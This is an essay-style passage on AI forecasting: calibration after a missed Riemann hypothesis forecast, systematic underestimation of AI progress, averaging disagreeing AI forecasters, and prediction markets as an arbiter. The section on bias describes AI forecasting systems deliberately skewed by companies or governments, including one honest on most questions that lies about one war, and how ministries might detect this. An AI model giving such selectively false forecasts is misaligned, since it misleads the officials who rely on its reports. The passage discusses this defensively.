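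In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous mathematics questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In November a proof found with AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

The 5% forecast scores very badly on that question, but even when a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. Over 20 independent forecasts of 5%, the chance of at least one such surprise is 64%. A forecaster who never has one is probably setting those probabilities too high.

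The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still evidence against the forecaster who gave it a 5% chance. If a rival had said 30%, the proof would favour the rival by 6 to 1. But each time the two made those same forecasts about an event that didn't happen, the result would favour the 5% forecaster by about 1.36 to 1, so six such non-events would cancel the miss. Anyone who remembers only the proof will overrate the rival.

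A pattern of errors in the same direction is more worrying. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected more progress than most people, but he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

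Todd's tally provides less independent evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. If AI improves faster than expected, it will beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so dozens of misses may reflect one mistake. Misses that recur year after year are stronger evidence. Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he spoke to deny there is a problem. If forecasters were equally likely to be too cautious or too bold each year, they would be too cautious five years in a row only about 3% of the time.

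An institution should therefore be wary of low forecasts for advances in AI and for events that depend on those advances, such as a new kind of cyberattack. The error gives it little reason to distrust the same forecaster on elections or interest rates, where it can check a separate track record.

The public may not make this distinction. In experiments, people who saw a model make mistakes often abandoned it for a worse human forecaster, and a headline about a missed breakthrough could have the same effect. An institution could prepare people by reporting each year how often events with the same forecast happened. It might report, for example, that 11 of the 200 events it gave a 5% chance took place. People would then be less likely to see the next surprise as a scandal.

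### When AI forecasters disagree

Suppose a ministry asks two AI forecasters how likely a war is and gets estimates of 8% and 32%. The systems may have answered different questions. Even the human superforecaster whom Alexander asked about colds gave a range of 5 to 10% because the wording was ambiguous. If both systems mean the same thing by "war", staff can give each one the other's sources and ask again. If a system's forecast rises from 8% to 25% after it reads three new articles, it had probably missed something the first time.

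If they still disagree, averaging is a sensible default. The average of forecasts a and b has a Brier score equal to

average of the two scores − (a − b)²/4

So whether or not war comes, 20% will score 0.0144 better than picking one of these two forecasts at random would on average. The ministry can do better still by favouring the more accurate system, but only if it has a long enough record to know which that is. The disagreement matters only if it affects the decision. It does here, with a 10% threshold for evacuating, but forecasts of 15% and 32% would both lead to evacuation.

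Averaging works less well when someone has biased one of the forecasters. Alexander worries that a company might bias its own system, that governments might force bias on AI systems in their own countries, or that bias might enter through the training data. A good overall record can hide it. Suppose a system makes one forecast per country per year, and gives a 20% chance of a coup in 100 forecasts for allied countries and 100 for rival ones. Coups follow in 30 of the allied cases and 10 of the rival cases. The system looks perfectly calibrated over all 200 forecasts, but it underestimated the risk for allies and overestimated it for rivals. A ministry can find this bias by scoring the two groups separately.

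That check would miss a supplier that was honest on thousands of ordinary questions and lied about one war. Taking the median forecast from several independent suppliers is a better defence. But the supplier that disagrees with the rest may be the only one telling the truth, so someone should still read its reasons.

### Prediction markets as arbiter

Alexander proposes letting prediction markets settle such disputes. AI systems would bet against one another, and people could either trust the one that won the most money or use the market price without trusting any single system. If a biased forecaster pushed the price too low, the others could profit by correcting it. AI agents cost so little to run that hundreds of them could bet on questions too obscure to attract human experts. Rival politicians could also cite the same market price instead of each choosing the AI system they prefer.

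The market price is the more promising part of the proposal, because profit is a poor measure of judgement about wars. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed and diligence, since a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was only about 40th partway through the summer one.

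A market also can't correct an error all its traders share. Hundreds of agents built on the same few language models might all underestimate AI progress, as human and AI forecasters did in the summer of 2026. A rich government could move the price on an obscure question for a while. Alexander himself mentions gamblers who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have cost them money.

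For a foreign ministry, the main difficulty with prediction markets may be keeping its questions secret. It would have to publish a question to get a price from a public market, and a question about whether an ally was about to fall into civil war could frighten investors and embarrass the ally. The ministry could run a private market among AI forecasters, but it would have to persuade everyone else that it hadn't chosen the traders to get the price it wanted.
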